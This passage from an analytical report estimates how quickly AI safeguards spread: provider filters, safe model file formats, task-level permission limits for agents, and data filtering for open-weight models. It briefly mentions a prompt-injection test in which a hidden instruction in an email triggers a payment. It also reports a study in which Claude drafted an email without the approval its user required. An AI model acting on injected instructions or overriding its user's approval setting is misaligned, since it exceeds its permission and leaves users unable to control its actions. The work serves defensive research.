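The PHP case supports Kapoor and colleagues' view more clearly, because AI helped find the flaws but millions of site owners still had to install the fix. The cryptography case is mixed, since an organisational decision brought the switch forward, as that view predicts, but the companies made the decision because of what their models could do.

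The record of safer model files is a cleaner test, because converting them already took almost no labour. Hugging Face's converter needed no AI. Owners left most of its requests open but accepted nearly all of those made by Hugging Face's own staff. The file and the work were much the same, so trust and attention probably explain a good part of the difference, though staff may also have approached more active owners. AI could help with one of the owners' worries by running the old and new versions side by side and reporting any difference, but it can't make an owner who has abandoned a model read the message.

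Where each deployer has to install a safeguard, AI will probably speed up the parts of the work that someone can check. An agent could list every tool a company's assistant can use, find data sources that nobody has labelled, and test whether a hidden instruction in an email can trigger a payment. Deciding whether the assistant should be able to make payments at all is more open-ended, because it depends on how much risk the company will accept and how much convenience its customers will give up. A manager who answers for the losses will want to make that decision personally.

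## How to estimate how long a safeguard will take to spread

Forecasts of how fast AI safeguards will spread disagree partly because people have different safeguards in mind. A provider can add a filter to its own servers in a day, but a permission limit may spread only as thousands of deployers decide how much convenience to give up. Six questions help distinguish fast cases from slow ones.

| Question | How the answer affects the adoption lag |
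|---|---|
| Is the fix complete? | People install a complete fix once. A partial fix needs new versions as attackers adapt, and each version has its own lag. |
| How many parties must act? | One provider can act alone. The Android web-page fix needed Google, manufacturers, network operators and phone owners. |
| Who pays and who benefits? | A company that pays to protect strangers has little reason to hurry. |
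| Is it on by default? | Programming teams benefited from protections that web frameworks applied automatically and mostly ignored the optional ones. |
| How fast does the installed base change? | If new systems soon outnumber old ones, a safe default can protect most systems without anyone touching an old one. |
| Can outsiders see whether it is there? | Customers can't reward a protection they can't see, and researchers can't count it. |

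The answers can conflict. A complete fix often blocks something existing software does, and people then switch the fix off, as Flair's developers did with PyTorch's safe loader.

### Why people put off prevention

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), the sociologist Everett Rogers drew on more than 2,000 studies of how new ideas spread. He used the term "preventive innovation" for something people adopt to avoid an unwanted event. Examples include seat belts, insurance policies and preparations for an earthquake. People have little motivation to adopt these because the event may never happen even if they do nothing. Rogers found that adoption is often quite slow, even when people see the need and can easily get the innovation. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), he also attributed slow adoption to the delay before any reward.

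Parameterised queries fit this description well. They benefit a company by preventing break-ins, but a company that hasn't had one can't tell whether the queries prevented it or it was lucky.

Rogers also described a large gap between approval and use. In surveys from countries such as India and Pakistan, at least 80% of parents of child-bearing age knew about family planning and approved of it, but only 15% or 20% used it. Poor access and side effects probably explain some of that gap. Still, a survey in which companies say they favour a safeguard is weak evidence of how many will install it.

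Sometimes an event closes the gap. Rogers called such an event a "cue-to-action" and gave the example of a pregnancy scare that leads a woman to start using contraception. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in current cryptography seem to have had the same effect, since both companies then brought forward a switch they had already planned.

A trial can also speed up decisions. In one experiment, Iowa farmers who got a free trial of a new weed spray decided about a year sooner. A deployer could try a permission limit by first running it in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

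*Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023) reports a Finnish survey of 284 people about renting a solar panel in a solar park or buying solar electricity. The researchers expected the preventive side of solar power, its help in limiting climate change, to put people off, but it was the strongest predictor of an intention to sign up. However, the respondents found the survey on an electricity company's website, and they reported intentions, not purchases. The researchers also suggest that customers feel the benefit at once, because they know they are now using renewable power.

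Immediate benefits can therefore help a preventive measure spread. Safetensors, for example, has benefits unrelated to preventing attacks. *CryptoTensors* (2025) explains that a program can load part of a large model from a safetensors file, which greatly reduces the memory it needs at any one time.

### The NCSC's score for how easy a fix is

*A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2025, offers a way to decide whether a software maker had any excuse for a vulnerability. It gives each kind of fix 1 to 3 points each for cost, how little people know about it, and technical difficulty. A fix with a total of 3 or 4 is easy, 5 or 6 is medium, and 7 to 9 is hard. A vulnerability is "unforgivable" if an easy fix would have dealt with it.

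| Fix | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output encoding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
| Sandbox | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 (medium) |
| Separation of privileges | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (medium) |
| Safer library or framework | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (medium) |
| Safer programming language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 (hard) |

In one NCSC example, a software maker fixed an SQL injection flaw with three changes. It replaced a query built by joining strings with a safer database library (rated medium for ease), removed a function (medium) and cleared some variables before use (easy). The NCSC calls the flaw unforgivable because one of the three changes was easy. But the change that dealt with the unsafe query was the library, which was rated only medium. If the maker had needed only the library, the flaw would not have counted as unforgivable under the NCSC's rule.

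The scores assume that developers build the fix in from the start, and the NCSC warns that adding it later is dramatically more costly and difficult. But the NCSC doesn't apply this assumption consistently. It justifies the 3 for the feasibility of a safer language partly by how long Chrome would take to move its existing C++ code. For a new program, 8 is probably too high.

The total alone also predicts speed poorly. Output encoding has the best possible score, yet cross-site scripting still tops MITRE's list. Google cut Android's memory errors by about 84% in five years, even though changing language has the worst score in the NCSC's table. The method measures how hard a fix is for one developer, but not how many developers have to apply it or whether they gain anything.

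The score is more useful for testing whether weak incentives cause the delay, because that test requires estimating a fix's difficulty beforehand. If a fix that scored as easy spreads slowly, its difficulty can't be the main reason.

### When a few providers serve most users

Suppose a few providers account for 70% of the use of AI models and all of them install a safeguard on the same day. The other 30% consists of smaller providers and customers who run their own systems, and they take four years on average. Both numbers are assumptions. If the remaining users adopt the safeguard at a steady rate, the calculation is:

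```
coverage after t years = 0.70 + 0.30 × (1 - e^(-t/4))

after 1 year:   0.70 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 77%
after 4 years:  0.70 + 0.30 × 0.63 = 89%
```

Coverage reaches 70% on the first day but takes a little over seven years to reach 95%. This safeguard would look like a quick success to someone who studied only the leading providers, even though the lag among the remaining users is much like those for older software.

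Two studies provide checks on the four-year delay. About 39% of the older Hugging Face repositories that Casey and colleagues studied had gained a safetensors file within two years of the format's release, which matches a steady rate with a mean delay of four years. The phones that Thomas and colleagues measured had a much shorter mean delay, about 1.3 years. If the remaining 30% of AI use adopted the safeguard at that rate, coverage would be 86% after one year and 99% after four.

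The formula assumes that everyone adopts the safeguard eventually. If 5% of use is on systems whose owners have abandoned them, coverage can't go above 95%.

### When new systems outnumber old ones

A safe default can spread even if nobody updates anything. Suppose 1,000 companies use an AI agent when its maker turns on a protection for new customers only. If the number of companies using the agent doubles every year and none stops using it, there will be 4,000 after two years. The 3,000 new ones, or 75% of the total, will have the protection.

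```
coverage after t years = 1 - 2^(-t / years needed to double)
```

The result depends heavily on growth:

| Time to double | Coverage after 2 years | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 4.3 years |
| 3.5 years | 33% | 15 years |
| 6 years | 21% | 26 years |

Google assumed the six-year doubling time for code in its memory-safety simulation. NCSC cites research that found source code doubling every 3.5 years on average. Yearly doubling is an assumption about AI agents. It has some support from Anthropic, which found coding agents in use in more than twice the proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025. That proportion can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%.

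The 75% figure also makes it easy to miss that 1,000 deployments are as exposed as before. An attacker who searches the internet for unprotected systems will find just as many.

Some new customers will turn the protection off, too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users gave it more freedom. If customers turned the protection off in 20% of the new deployments in the example, coverage after two years would be 60%, and the number of unprotected deployments would rise from 1,000 to 1,600.

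Model files show this dilution. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and reports pickle files in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. If all the older repositories stayed popular and unchanged, adding the new ones would lower the overall share to about 32%, while the number of popular repositories with a pickle file would rise from about 7,500 to 8,400.

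### Estimates for four safeguards

The ranges in the last row of this table are rough judgements based on the two calculations and their assumed inputs. Each range starts when the safeguard becomes publicly available, except the one for open-weight models, which starts now.

| | Filter on a provider's servers | Safe file format | Task-level permission limits for agents | Dangerous material left out of an open-weight model |
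|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete? | No | Yes, for code hidden in the file | Yes, for actions the agent can't take | No |
| Who must act? | A few providers | Thousands of publishers | Agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms | Every maker of a capable open-weight model |
| Who pays and who benefits? | The provider pays, and strangers benefit | The publisher pays a little, and users get safer, faster loading | The deployer pays in convenience and avoids some losses | The maker pays, and strangers benefit |
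| On by default? | Yes, once installed | For most new popular models | Rarely | Yes, in every copy |
| How fast does the base change? | Within days | New models soon outnumber old ones | Fast at present | Old copies never change |
| Can outsiders check? | Only by trying attacks | Yes | Partly | Yes, by testing the model |
| Estimated lag | 70% of use within a year, 90% in 2 to 5 years | 90% of popular models in 7 to 11 years | Half of deployments in 3 to 8 years | Half of popular models in 2 to 7 years |

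### Filters on a provider's servers

Three leading companies strengthened their protections within a few months of one another, so allowing the main providers a year to install a working filter is generous. The first calculation gives the rest of the range. Going from 70% of use to 90% takes 1.4 years if everyone else is as quick as the Android phones, and 4.4 years if their mean delay is four years.

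If open-weight models that people run on their own computers account for more than a tenth of use, coverage will never reach 90%. Even a safeguard that covers 90% of use may cover a much smaller share of the danger, since people intent on misuse can switch to models without it.

Testing this range would require providers to publish the share of requests that pass through each filter, including requests to their older models. If the figure were below 70% a year after the filter became available, the estimate would be too optimistic. Researchers could get a rougher answer by sending the same known attacks to every major product each quarter and recording which products block them.

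### Safe model files

Most publishers of new popular models now avoid pickle, so how much longer safetensors takes to replace it depends mainly on old files. Figures from Kellas and colleagues and Qin and colleagues imply that the collection of popular repositories grew by about 60% in a year, if none dropped out. If that growth continues and 9.3% of new repositories still include pickle, the share of all popular repositories that include it will fall below 10% in late 2033, 11 years after the release of safetensors. If publishers cut the figure for new repositories to 5%, the overall share will fall below 10% in about 2030.

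Both versions predict that between 15% and 18% of popular repositories will contain a pickle file in mid-2028. A share above 25% or below 10% then would show that the range is wrong.

Researchers would have to count the same kind of repository each time. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the safetensors format in only 6.6% of the models released with weights on Hugging Face. That count includes models hardly anyone downloads, so it is a poor measure of the danger to a typical user.

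### Permission limits in agents

Approval prompts are already common in agents. A stricter safeguard gives the agent only the permissions it needs for its current task and enforces the limit with ordinary code. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), computer scientists have considered this the ideal since 1975. Companies settled for permissions based on a person's job because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so a program can work out the permissions each time.

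That removes much of the labour, but developers may still be tempted to give agents broad access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which encourages developers to give them many tools and passwords at the start. Several parties also have to cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on agent developers to limit permissions to the task, deployers to decide when the agent needs fresh approval, and cloud platforms to provide isolated places for it to run.

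Permission controls in commercial agents still need a lot of improvement. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either asked the user for approval repeatedly or let another AI model decide, with little explanation. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the user had set it to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. The products are closed and change quickly, so the researchers could judge them only from the outside.

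In this estimate, the main toolkits take two to five years to turn on task-level limits by default. PyTorch took about two years to make its safe loader the default. If deployments then double every year, it will take another 1.4 years for half of them to have working limits when 20% of new customers switch the limits off, and 2.6 years when 40% do. If deployments double only every 3.5 years, the same opt-out rates give a range of five to nine years.

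*Ajar* (2026) tests an agent's defence by presenting it with actions that the task didn't require and recording which ones it allows. This would test the estimate better than counting the products that advertise permission limits, because a limit can be so loose that it blocks almost nothing. The estimated range would be too long if most deployed agents refused such actions before 2029, and too short if the main toolkits still left the limits optional in 2031. Researchers should also record how often the limits block legitimate work, since that is probably the main reason people would switch them off.

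### Protections inside open-weight models

A maker that leaves dangerous material out of a model's training data pays for the filtering and accepts any loss of the model's ability in related subjects, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Rogers's account of prevention suggests that many makers will wait for a law or a serious incident before they do this.

This is the most weakly supported of the four estimates, because its growth rate comes from popular Hugging Face repositories in general. At 60% a year, new models outnumber old ones after about a year and a half, so two years is realistic only if nearly every maker starts now. If makers took three years to start and 40% of new models still lacked the protection after that, half of popular models would have it after about seven years.

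It isn't realistic to set a date by which a safeguard will have spread widely enough to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone who wants dangerous help needs only one capable model without the safeguard, and people can keep copies of today's models indefinitely. Old model files can also stay popular for years, as the pickle-only models on Hugging Face did.

Researchers can test open-weight protections more easily than a provider's filters, because they can download the models. Each year they could train the most popular capable models further on a small set of dangerous examples and see whether the missing knowledge comes back. If most models resisted within two years, or few did after seven, the range would be wrong. Researchers could also compare what the oldest unprotected models provide with what people can find without AI. If those models no longer gave any extra help, they would stop mattering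 even though nobody had fixed them.
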